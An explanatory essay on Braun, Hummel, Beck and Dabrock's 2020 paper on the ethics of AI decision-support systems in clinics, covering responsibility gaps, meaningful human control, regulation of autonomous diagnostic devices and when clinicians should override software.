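# "Primer on an ethics of AI-based decision support systems in the clinic" by Braun, Hummel, Beck and Dabrock

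## The paper and the debate on medical AI before 2020

In *Primer on an ethics of AI-based decision support systems in the clinic* (2020), Matthias Braun, Patrik Hummel, Susanne Beck and Peter Dabrock examine how AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) affect the ethics of medical decisions. These systems learn from data and give clinicians or patients a diagnosis, a prediction or a treatment recommendation. The article is a conceptual analysis, with no experiment or survey of its own. It defends two hypotheses: that such systems change how clinicians, patients and machines interact, and that these changes undercut common assumptions about trustworthiness, transparency, agency and responsibility. In response, the authors sketch a notion of "meaningful human control", which requires that people keep real authority over what an automated system does, so that they can be responsible for it.

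Braun and Hummel were the main authors, and Beck and Dabrock commented on every part. At the time, Braun, Hummel and Dabrock worked at the Institute for Systematic Theology in Erlangen. Beck worked at the Institute for Criminal Law and Criminology in Hannover, which helps explain why an article on ethics spends so much time on liability. The German Ministry for Health funded DABIGO, one of the two research projects behind the article, and the Ministry of Education and Research funded the other, vALID.

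*Primer on an ethics of AI-based decision support systems in the clinic* is cited with two dates, 2020 and 2021, because the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published it online in April 2020 but did not include it in an issue until December 2021 (volume 47, number 12). The German National Library's catalogue dates it to 2020, while the theological index IxTheo dates it to 2021.

### Medical AI as the authors found it

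Much of the optimism of those years came from image analysis. Braun and colleagues cite convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to sort pictures from labelled examples, which, according to reports at the time, matched or beat dermatologists at telling benign moles from malignant ones. A Google algorithm detected two kinds of diabetic eye damage in pictures of the retina about as accurately as ophthalmologists, and Microsoft was helping to develop software to outline tumours in scans. These claims were about classifying pictures. A good score on a set of images doesn't show whether a program could do the rest of a dermatologist's work, such as deciding which mole to photograph, what else might explain it and what the patient wants done about it.

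IBM's Watson for Oncology had the more ambitious task of recommending treatments for cancer patients. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine*, a 2019 article, reports that the system had processed nearly 15 million pages of medical content by the end of 2015, but that its recommendations were not based on its own insights into that material. Physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, specified how patients with particular characteristics should be treated. Hospitals with fewer specialists relied on the system more heavily, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT published in Scientific American.

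In July 2018, Fortune relayed another STAT report on documents describing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The trainers had used hypothetical cases instead of real patient data. IBM called the account inaccurate and outdated and said 230 hospitals were using its oncology and genomics products. Fortune added that no patients had been harmed. IBM later discontinued Watson for Oncology (Advisory Board, *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?*, 2021) and sold the Watson Health business to a private equity firm in 2022 (*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*).

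In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) collected 26 studies that compared Watson's recommendations with doctors' choices. Agreement ranged from 23.2%, among 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea, to 95.83%, among 24 ovarian cancer patients in China. Agreement is a weak measure of the advice's quality, since the doctors may be wrong, but one South Korean study of colorectal cancer shows how the advice could become outdated. After the country began to reimburse biologic drugs, doctors prescribed them while Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy, and agreement in metastatic disease fell from 64.2% to 20.3%.

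Braun and colleagues mention Watson in only one sentence, as an example of AI that personalises cancer care, and leave out the 2018 reports. Watson is also an awkward example for them, because much of their argument concerns systems that find correlations by themselves.

The older way to build decision support is to write down rules. Wu and colleagues describe programs in the form of decision trees, which follow the branches of a clinical guideline from the features of a patient and a tumour to a treatment. Anyone who doubts the result can trace it back along the branches. These programs have trouble with cases the guideline doesn't cover. When researchers compared one such program, Oncoguide, with the decisions of colorectal cancer teams, the two agreed in 81% of 109 cases, and for 92% of the disagreements the guideline had no recommendation.

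A learning system starts from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build one that detects melanoma, developers supply photographs with labels such as "malignant", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit the labels. The network learns a correlation between patterns in the picture and the label. No dermatologist may have noticed this correlation before, and it may also have nothing to do with the disease. The drawback is that such systems are opaque, meaning that users, and often designers, cannot tell how or why a system produced a given output.

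Watson fell between the two designs. Wu and colleagues class it as a knowledge-based system that drew on guidelines and the New York hospital's expertise, with only limited machine learning. An oncologist in Seoul who disagreed with Watson was therefore largely disagreeing with doctors at that hospital.

### Deciding together, and answering for it

Even before AI, medical ethics had an ideal of shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient weigh the evidence and the patient's preferences together. For example, a man with a slow-growing prostate tumour might have to choose between surgery now and regular check-ups. His doctor can use studies to explain the risks of each option, but he has to tell the doctor how much he would mind the side effects of surgery. If a program recommends surgery, they have another piece of evidence to weigh, and perhaps neither knows how good it is.

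The standard framework for judging such decisions comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Its four principles are respect for the patient's autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. By 2020, expert groups had also published many lists of principles for AI. Some scholars wanted to add explicability to the four traditional principles, partly so that people could check a system for bias against particular groups of patients.

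The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. Suppose a hospital's warning software misses a case of sepsis and the patient dies. One team collected the training data, another built the model, a manager bought it, a technician connected it to the hospital's records, and a doctor relied on it when it gave no warning. Any large hospital already has this problem, even without AI.

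A responsibility gap arises when an automated system causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven credit the idea to Andreas Matthias, who wrote about it in 2004. The argument is that we blame people for what they could foresee and control, but a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen.

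Writers on medical AI often conflate diffusion of responsibility, in which several agents could bear responsibility and no settled rule determines which of them does, with cases in which nobody had the knowledge or control that blame requires. A legislature can end diffusion by adopting a rule that assigns responsibility. When nobody meets the conditions for blame, however, a rule naming the doctor does little more than provide a defendant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that such attributions may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

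### From autonomous weapons to tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons systems would always operate under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the same ministry had written that an unmanned aircraft could fire based on its own sensor data, without human authorisation, and that this could be "entirely legal" if the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. Article 36, a British campaign group on weapons law, compared the two statements in *Killer Robots*. The group pointed out that some human always sets some parameters of a mission, so requiring "human control" alone rules out very little.

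Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* control over each attack. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, which credits Article 36 with coining the term, reviewed its use a year later in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). Many states had welcomed the phrase at an expert meeting that May, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. Some people thought control required an operator to make every critical decision. Others thought careful design and predictable behaviour could be enough, without a human "in the loop", meaning a person whose decision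 the system must wait for. UNIDIR was fairly relaxed about this disagreement, since the laws of war already contain undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were more concerned about leaving the term undefined, because engineers cannot design a system to meet an undefined requirement. They also thought that having a human in the loop proves little about human control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop, and so is a doctor who clicks "accept" on the fortieth alert of a night shift. The doctor may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

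Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help a stranger fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

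The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and to the facts that bear on them, across a range of circumstances, including ones that have not come up yet. Their illustration is a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but did so by relying on the snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The clinical counterpart might be a skin classifier trained on photographs in which doctors had usually laid a ruler beside the suspicious moles, which would score well by detecting the rulers. A system can also fail to track reasons. For example, a patient might be willing to give up some months of life to avoid another round of chemotherapy. If the software ranks treatments by survival alone, and the clinic follows the ranking whatever the patient says, the software and staff together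 fail to track a reason that plainly matters.

The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does. Similarly, a drunk driver has no proper control at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

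The same person must have both kinds of understanding. The engineers of the sepsis software, for example, might know that it performs badly on patients who take a certain drug, but assume that the doctors will catch those cases. The doctors know that they are responsible for their patients, but nobody has told them about the drug. Everyone has half of the understanding that tracing requires, so the condition fails even though there was a human at every step. Telling the doctors about the drug would satisfy the condition without any change to the software.

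A system can meet both conditions and still be bad. A hospital that knowingly set its software to favour the cheapest treatment could have it under full control in this sense, and would be to blame for that reason. The definition also requires the system to track relevant human reasons without specifying whose. For weapons, the laws of war supply part of the answer. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun 2023), which shares two authors with the *Primer*, argues that the question is more open in medicine. It points out that individual preferences are fundamental to clinical decisions in a way they are not on the battlefield, and that in medicine failing to act often has severe consequences too. Its literature search, which ran to September 2021, found 42 texts that used the concept in connection with health, more than 80% of them from 2019 or later. The *Primer*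 was therefore fairly early in borrowing the concept, which it called "more or less fuzzy".

### Starting from the conditions instead of the principles

When the article came out, its authors explained their approach in a post on the publisher's blog, *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*. They argued that AI changes the situations in which doctors use it, and with them the conditions under which notions like agency or transparency apply at all. They therefore chose not to take the established principles of biomedical ethics and apply them to these situations, though they considered this the intuitive approach.

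Informed consent shows the difference. Under the principle of autonomy, doctors should have to tell patients when AI has contributed to a recommendation. That is reasonable, but this kind of consent requires a clinician who understands the basis of the recommendation well enough to explain it. If the system is opaque to her as well, she can follow the rule and the patient will still not be informed. Someone then has to work out what a sufficient explanation would be, when the patient needs it and who can give it.

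Braun and colleagues distinguish a tool that the clinician consults, rather like a stethoscope, from partly automated and fully automated systems. They expect ethical notions to shift differently for each of the three.

A defender of the four principles could fairly reply that applying them has always meant working out what they require in particular circumstances. Braun and colleagues grant that autonomy, justice and non-maleficence can offer guidance, and they ask for a framework that is sensitive to context. The two sides disagree mostly about where to begin, and Braun and colleagues start with the people and machines involved in a given clinical situation.

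## The 2020 analysis: three relationships and four ethical notions

Braun and colleagues sort AI-DSS into three types, adapting a scheme by Yu and colleagues. A conventional system takes in patient data and gives the clinician a statement to consider. For example, a dermatologist might submit a photograph of a mole and get back an 80% probability of melanoma. An integrative system can also request and gather patient data itself, and it both shows its results to the clinician and writes them into the patient's electronic record. A fully automated system also makes the decision, without a clinician.

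The step from conventional to integrative decision support affects what the doctor knows. A dermatologist who took the photograph knows what the software analyzed. If the software collected the data and filed its own estimate, the next doctor to open the record will find that estimate among the lab results, perhaps without knowing what it is based on.

### How the three relationships change

The relationship between clinician and machine raises the question of who has authority over the decision. Even a conventional system can reduce the clinician's authority, because it shapes what other people expect of her. A fully automated system replaces part of her reasoning. She also comes to depend on the people who designed and calibrated the software, because their choices influence her decisions. Braun and colleagues think this blurs the border between research and care.

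The software adds evidence to a decision that clinician and patient are supposed to share. The evidence may be welcome, but it may also contradict what they had already concluded, and they then have to reconsider their beliefs and preferences until these fit together again. With a conventional system, the clinician can still lead the conversation with the patient. An integrative system gathers data without her, so she may have to explain a result she did not request. With full automation, the patient may have no clinician to talk to about the decision.

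The relationship between patient and machine is the newest of the three. Patients supply data, perhaps hoping to get better care or help others. The software then shapes their treatment, for instance by prompting them to take their medicine. Braun and colleagues leave open whether this will give patients more of a say or make them more vulnerable. They worry most about people who have no concrete idea how the software reached a recommendation or whether its training data were biased.

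Braun et al. also write that patients who agree to the use of an AI-DSS typically help to train it. That isn't true of every product. In the Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that MelaFind and Nevisense, two devices for assessing suspicious moles, have algorithms that do not change with the lesions they encounter in use. A manufacturer could still collect patients' data to develop its next version.

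### Autonomous tests from 2018 to late 2026

In 2018, two years before Braun and colleagues treated full automation as a "limiting case", the FDA permitted the sale of something close to it. The device, IDx-DR, checks the retina for diabetic damage. The FDA (2018) called it the first medical device to use AI to detect more than a mild level of the disease. According to Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018), it was the first the agency had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

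According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the company enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who operated the camera had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Three expert readers then graded a separate, more detailed set of images without seeing the software's results. Of the 819 patients with usable results from both the software and the readers, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 89.5% of the other patients.

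IDx-DR is hard to place in the typology. The software reads the image without a clinician, but under its label, physicians are to review the results and advise patients about referral. Whether this counts as full automation depends on whether "the decision" means the diagnosis or what happens next, which Braun and colleagues don't specify. The software also works independently only on a narrow task. According to its label, for instance, it does not screen for glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk.

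Other companies followed. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists five later clearances for this kind of test: two for Digital Diagnostics, two for AEYE Health and one for Eyenuk. It also lists one adverse-event report, from 2025, which mentions glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. The low count is weak evidence about safety, since doctors may never learn of the cases a screening test missed.

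England has gone further with skin cancer. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices, said that hospitals could use DERM, a Skin Analytics product that assesses images of suspicious lesions. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, the recommendation is conditional and lasts three years, while researchers gather evidence on whether DERM works and is worth its cost. NICE updated its plan for gathering that evidence in March 2026 but did not change the recommendation.

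The NHS is already using DERM without waiting for the results. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that the system went live across 18 hospital trusts in the South East in October 2026. It can discharge people with harmless lesions without a dermatologist seeing them. Four months earlier, Skin Analytics (2026) had announced certification for a version that makes autonomous assessments using an ordinary smartphone.

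However, the company's founder, Daly, writes in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that NICE wants a dermatologist to review DERM's assessment of people with the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. So the same software in the same hospital may be fully automated for a pale patient and conventional for a dark-skinned one. Its type depends on what the hospital lets it do and for whom, and can't be determined from the algorithm alone.

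The FDA's 2026 order on skin-lesion software is much more restrictive. It covers software that gives additional information to physicians trained in diagnosing skin cancer, and the label must state that the device is not a standalone diagnostic. Manufacturers must show that physicians are more accurate with the device than without it. The software by itself must normally detect at least 90% of the lesions most likely to spread. The order doesn't cover general screening or triage. The agency would need more data for those uses, according to the Federal Register notice.

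US rules for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, are less settled. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risks of devices that use generative AI and monitor them once they are in use. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some legal experts were concerned about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

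### Trustworthiness

Braun and colleagues argue that these changes in who does what disturb four ethical notions, beginning with trustworthiness. Clinicians want software that is easy to use and is based on a proper analysis of risks and benefits. Patients want better care, and most would prefer to keep a clinician who talks to them and can check the software's output against her own experience. Both groups need their data protected. They also need the law to set an acceptable level of risk in advance, so that anyone harmed by a breach can seek redress.

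These wishes can conflict. NHS England hopes DERM will free up dermatologists and cut waiting times, and a worried patient may well be glad to hear sooner that a mole is harmless. But DERM saves time by removing the clinician whom many patients want to keep.

Braun and colleagues argue that ethical principles alone don't resolve this, because mistakes can enter at every step from collecting the data to using the finished system, and because patients' openness to AI varies between tools and countries. For example, the principle of non-maleficence requires a clinic to avoid harm, but it doesn't settle whether missing 25 of 198 people with eye disease, as happened in the IDx-DR trial, is acceptable. That depends partly on whether those patients would otherwise have had an eye examination at all.

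### Transparency

Opacity here can mean that people don't know *how* a system computed its output, or that they don't know *why* the output should be true. Engineers could print out every number in a mole classifier, but nobody could follow the calculation from the pixels to the diagnosis. If the engineers simplified it to a formula with five features, a dermatologist could work through it on paper and know how it reached its answer. She still might not know why one of those features is associated with cancer, or whether it has any causal connection with the disease.

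Explanations can also come at different times. Before a patient shares photographs of her mole, she may want to know what the software will do with them. Once she has a result, she will want to know what about the mole led to it. A hospital could answer the first question well with a leaflet and still be unable to answer the second. Even with a good technical explanation, the clinician still has to put it into words the patient can use.

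Braun and colleagues discuss patient autonomy through informed consent and shared decision-making rather than listing it as a fifth notion. They add that better evidence sometimes reveals how uncertain a choice is. If the software shows that two treatments have nearly equal expected benefits, the clinician can hardly justify choosing one without asking the patient.

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* objects that this literature, including the 2020 article, gives patients too small a role. It proposes treating them as "fellow workers" who help to interpret the output. The criticism is a little harsh, since Braun and colleagues do ask clinician and patient to evaluate the evidence jointly. But they expect the patient to contribute mainly preferences, expectations and concerns. A patient might also have evidence about the diagnosis, such as knowing that the mole in the photograph has looked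 the same since childhood.

### Agency and responsibility

Clinicians have always relied on one another's judgement, but with an AI-DSS, part of the judgement comes from software. The software may draw a dermatologist's attention to one mole out of thirty or give her a probability before she has made up her mind. Braun and colleagues say that agency is then shared, and that ethics needs a better account of it. That account would have to cover who is involved, whether the machine influences decisions or makes them, and how much the people can be presumed to understand.

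Braun and colleagues call for this account but do not provide it. On the publisher's blog, they ask whether a system should have authority in its own right, and leave the question open. This makes "shared agency" hard to assess. A thermometer also affects what a doctor decides, but nobody says it shares her agency. The strongest reason to treat AI differently is probably that its output can be a conclusion, such as "melanoma" or "operate", which competes with the doctor's own.

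Shared agency makes the problem of many hands worse. When something goes wrong, it may be impossible to prove whose mistake caused it, because nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its output. Hospitals also buy these systems to hand over part of the decision, so it seems less fair to hold the doctor fully accountable for it. Braun and colleagues fear that injured patients will go without compensation and that the public will respond by demanding overly strict rules. Bleher and Braun later developed this part of the argument into a theory in *Diffused responsibility* (2022).

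### When the software and the dermatologist disagree

Braun and colleagues' more distinctive claim is that the four notions are entangled, so a problem with one becomes a problem with the others. Suppose, for example, that a man shows a dermatologist a mole on his back. She thinks it is harmless, but a conventional system reports that it is probably a melanoma.

If a colleague had disagreed with her, she could have asked why, and the colleague might have pointed to an irregular edge she had overlooked. The software doesn't explain its output, which may be based on that edge or on a pen mark on the skin. She therefore can't weigh the grounds for its output against her own. She can only compare its track record with hers, which leaves her less able to make an informed decision even though she has more information than before.

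She then has to talk to the patient, who is less able than she is to judge the output. If she recommends removing the mole only because the software flagged it, he may wonder what her own opinion is worth. If she advises leaving it, she is asking him to trust her over a warning that neither of them can explain. Either way, he can't give properly informed consent, and their relationship may suffer.

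Responsibility also gives her a reason to follow the software, regardless of whether it is right. If she leaves the mole and it turns out to be cancer, a lawyer will find the warning in the record, whereas removing a harmless mole leaves the man with a small scar and probably no complaint.

A fully automated system would not involve the dermatologist, so she would not face the dilemma of disagreeing with it. But the patient would lose the person who might have noticed a mistake.

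The example supports a modest version of the entanglement claim. Opacity weakens the dermatologist's agency, which strains the patient's trust, so a hospital that looks at each notion separately will miss part of the problem. Braun and colleagues also claim that the notions change one another's *meaning*, which is harder to see here. The dermatologist still owes her patient honesty and competent care in the same sense as before, although both are now harder to provide.

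### Opaque tools and London's objection

One common response is that AI only assists clinicians, so they keep the final responsibility. Braun and colleagues reply that as systems become more complex, it becomes less plausible to expect a clinician to question the output. They conclude that either responsible clinicians can give up useful but opaque tools, or society can rethink who is responsible and liable.

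The philosopher Alex London had already attacked an assumption behind this argument in 2019. He argued that medicine has never depended on explaining why its treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Clinicians' own judgement is opaque too, since they often can't say exactly how they weighed a patient's age against her other illnesses. London therefore thinks that a system's accuracy in tests matters most, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models will lead to avoidable deaths.

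London applies this to a well-known case in which a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated people with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. London concludes that the program was right about who would die under the care hospitals normally gave, and would become dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needed intensive care. Many people concluded from the case that doctors must be able to see how such programs work. London's safeguard is instead to test a system for a specific task and restrict it to that task.

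If London is right, Braun and colleagues have left out an option. A dermatologist could use an opaque classifier much as a psychiatrist uses lithium, relying on good trials and taking responsibility for using it on the right patients. She wouldn't have to give up the tool, and nobody would need a new theory of responsibility to explain her part in the decision.

But this option requires the trials that London wanted before hospitals adopted a system, which were prospective and measured clinically meaningful outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had links to registered prospective trials, and three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Some of the cleared devices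 may not need a study of deaths, for example if they only measure structures in a scan, but very few meet London's standard.

The comparison with lithium also fails when the software's output contradicts the doctor's judgment, because a drug doesn't provide a second opinion. An overall accuracy of 90% is little help to the dermatologist with the disputed mole, who needs to know how often the software is right when its assessment differs from that of a dermatologist like her. That figure could be much lower. The FDA's requirement that physicians do better with the software than without it is closer to what she needs, but it still concerns average performance over many patients.

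Even an imperfect explanation might help her with the individual case. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate accounts of a system's workings, produced after the fact, can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. That would make explanation a useful addition to testing, but would not make it a requirement for using a system. Ethicists disagree on whether it should be one, according to a 2024 systematic review, *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*.

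London's argument also does not resolve the question of liability. A test that finds 87% of cases will miss the other 13% even when everyone uses it correctly, and someone has to bear the resulting losses. A fully transparent test with the same error rate would raise the same problem, so Braun and colleagues have a good reason to reconsider liability, but it is different from the one they rely on, which is opacity.

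## Meaningful human control, from the 2020 proposal to the criticism of 2026

Braun and colleagues include new liability rules in a broader proposal for meaningful human control, where AI-DSS remain auxiliary tools. Under this proposal, a person must think through and approve important clinical choices, such as which treatment to give, who gets scarce resources and which risks to accept.

Taken literally, this would forbid fully automated systems from making important choices, although Braun and colleagues include such systems in their typology. How much it forbids depends largely on what counts as approval. When DERM discharges a patient in the South East of England without a dermatologist, no clinician approves the discharge, but the NHS has approved the arrangement that allows it. Braun and colleagues don't say whether the NHS's approval is enough. The same question had already come up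 in the debate on weapons.

### Law, data and clinical authority

Braun and colleagues list several legal options without choosing among them. Legislators could introduce strict liability, under which someone pays for harm regardless of fault, or make insurance compulsory. They could require a human in the loop who is accountable for the decision. They could also create an "e-Person", a legal status for AI systems similar to that of a company. Braun and colleagues would judge each option by whether it promotes meaningful human control.

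That is an odd standard for judging compulsory insurance, which would compensate an injured patient but would not help the doctor understand the software better.

The suggestion about certification is more concrete. Before certifying a system, regulators could require evidence that it reliably improves patients' outcomes, that its makers assessed the risks properly and that they trained it to reduce bias. Clinics would take the certificate into account before using the system. The rule would be demanding, since hardly any of the cleared devices in Lunde's search had been studied for patient outcomes. Certification would give a dermatologist who can't inspect a classifier some reason to rely on it.

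Braun and colleagues think it inadequate to insist rigidly on rules about data inputs, such as collecting no more data than necessary and using it only for a stated purpose. Software can draw sensitive conclusions from ordinary records. For example, a woman might agree to share her pharmacy records without knowing that a program will use them to estimate her risk of addiction.

Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed a right to reasonable inferences to deal with this. For high-risk inferences, an organisation would have to disclose why the data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is acceptable for its purpose and whether it is accurate. Braun and colleagues reply that society would still have to negotiate what "reasonable" means in each context.

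Braun and colleagues suggest treating patients as "comanagers" of their data and of the processes that use it. Patients would need to know roughly how the system works, what will happen to their data and which other methods of diagnosis are available. The paper doesn't say what powers a comanager would have. These could range from correcting a false entry to vetoing a use of the data or sitting on the committee that buys the software.

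### Who has to justify a disagreement

The rest of the proposal concerns the clinician's authority to depart from the system's output. Braun and colleagues warn that as people come to expect more of these systems, the burden of proof may shift to the clinician who disagrees. A dermatologist who leaves a mole alone already needs a reason she could defend to colleagues. After such a shift, she would also have to justify disagreeing with the software, while a colleague who followed it would not have to justify anything.

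An interview study on melanoma detection, *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, gives one reason to expect this. If clinicians think of AI as an "expert guide", they have already accepted it as the better authority, which makes it hard to justify ignoring its advice.

The design of the software can have the same effect. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, describe image-analysis software that moves on to the next case when the doctor accepts a finding but demands a justification when she disagrees. A busy radiologist will soon learn that accepting is quicker. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or override its output. Omeljančiuk and colleagues point out that a system can allow this while the clinic still penalises it, because an override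 takes more time and may require extra tests. They want departing from the output to be as easy as accepting it.

Braun and colleagues would accept a shift in the burden of proof on two conditions. First, there must be sound evidence that relying on the system in the context at hand serves the patient's needs better than the alternatives. Second, people must deliberate on the remaining risks and uncertainties, and in particular the clinician must do so with the patient.

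They add that "deviance" is the wrong word because it assumes one right course of action. This objection is convincing for a choice between surgery and regular check-ups, but less so for a diagnosis. A mole is either a melanoma or not, even if nobody knows yet, so the case for deferring to an accurate system is strongest in diagnosis.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a clinician and a system each give a yes-or-no diagnosis in the same 100 cases. The clinician is right in 80 and the system in 86, and they disagree in 20.

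| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 73 | 7 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 13 | 7 |

If the clinician always defers to the system, 86 patients get the correct diagnosis, six more than if she works alone. On these figures, relying on it seems to pass the first test.

But she might do better by overriding the system in some of the 20 disagreements. This beats always deferring only if more than half of her overrides are right, because each correct override adds one correct diagnosis and each mistaken one loses one. If she overrode the system in exactly the seven cases where she is right, the total would rise to 93. If she overrode it in ten of the 20 at random, she would on average be right in 3.5 and wrong in 6.5, and the total would fall to 83.

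She is right in only 35% of the disagreements, so feeling confident isn't enough reason to override. She needs information to identify the disagreements in which she is right. She might see that the photograph includes a pen mark, or learn from the patient that the mole has looked the same since childhood.

A hospital could find out whether her overrides pass the 50% mark by recording them and checking what happened to the patients. Nobody examines a mole under a microscope if she decided to leave it, so the hospital would have to follow those patients for years.

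The 50% threshold also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose that missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as removing a harmless mole. Then the clinician should remove the mole if she thinks the chance of cancer is above one in eleven, whatever the system reports. Under a fair burden of proof, she would therefore need much stronger evidence to dismiss a warning from the system than to add her own.

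No accuracy study can supply the figure of ten, because it depends on the patient. A man whose father died of melanoma may choose a higher figure than a woman with a mole on her face. Completing the first test therefore requires some of the deliberation that Braun and colleagues ask for in the second.

There are also seven cases in which the clinician and the system agree and are both wrong. Rules about overrides, such as requiring clinicians to justify disagreeing with the system, will not catch these cases because there is no disagreement.

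Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that a more accurate system creates a duty to consult it but not to defer to it. The example supports them only if the clinician can tell when to override. They expect her to judge this through practical wisdom, which may well work when the patient's values are at stake. For a plain diagnosis, a clinician whose overrides are usually wrong would serve her patients better by deferring, however wise she is in other respects.

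### The uses of distrust

The 2020 article treats a loss of trust mainly as a danger. In *A Leap of Faith*, Braun, Bleher and Hummel (2021) give distrust a more positive role. An expert group appointed by the European Commission had called for AI to be trustworthy, and they argue that both supporters and critics of this idea misunderstand trust. In their view, people grant trust through leaps of faith, so it remains fragile and no formula can produce it. They value distrust because it allows people to do without a technology, limit its power and exercise meaningful human control.

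This usefully corrects the idea that a certificate and a good leaflet will make patients trust a system. It also changes what a hospital should aim for. On the 2021 view, a patient who refuses AI may be exercising control, whereas a hospital that treats trust only as a way to speed up acceptance would see that patient as a problem to solve.

Distrust helps when it leads someone to check the right thing, but it can also be mistaken. In the worked example, a clinician who distrusted the system in general and overrode it at random would harm her patients.

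Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, wants patients to be able to decline AI where this is legally and clinically feasible, and notes that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative. Omeljančiuk and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that a patient's right to consent to treatment should not extend to limiting the clinician's choice of diagnostic tools. Both positions appeal to meaningful human control, but Yu gives this control to patients, while Omeljančiuk and colleagues give it to clinicians.

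### What 42 texts meant by control

The review by Hille and colleagues, which Braun and Hummel co-wrote, shows how loosely writers on health had been using the concept of meaningful human control. Of the 42 texts in the review, 28 had only one or two paragraphs on it. The reviewers coded 168 passages by asking, for example, what control was for, who exercised it and when. Depending on the question, 103 to 161 of the passages contained no answer. Only eight of the 42 texts mentioned the tracking and tracing conditions.

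Where the passages did specify who was in control, it was clinicians 25 times, patients five times and designers four times. Hille and colleagues quote the comanager proposal from 2020 to illustrate what control by patients might involve, so even the small literature on patients relied partly on the authors' own earlier suggestion.

The review proposes dividing the work into three strands, which it calls enabling, enacting (or exercising) and evaluating control. In the earlier example, sepsis software performs badly on patients who take a certain drug. Its developers enable control by telling the hospital about the drug. A doctor exercises control by examining those patients herself instead of waiting for a warning. The hospital evaluates control by reviewing missed cases and reporting them to the developers, who can then improve the software. Each strand is meant to inform the others continually.

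Dividing the work this way makes some omissions easy to see. A hospital might train its doctors to override the software but never check whether they do or whether it helps. The literature had the same gap. The passages often named designers as the people who make control possible, but hardly any specified who should check that control exists. The only evaluators the reviewers could identify were executive authorities, mentioned twice.

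Hille and colleagues also warn that "meaningful human control" could become an empty label. A hospital could point to the doctor in charge of the software as if that settled whether the software belongs in the clinic.

The label could also protect doctors. One text in the review suggests that a surgeon could answer an accusation by showing that she had carried out her control duties over a surgical robot. This is fair if those duties gave her a real chance to prevent the harm. If she only had to watch a screen and press "confirm", the record would show that she had complied, but the patient would learn very little from it about whether anyone had been in control.

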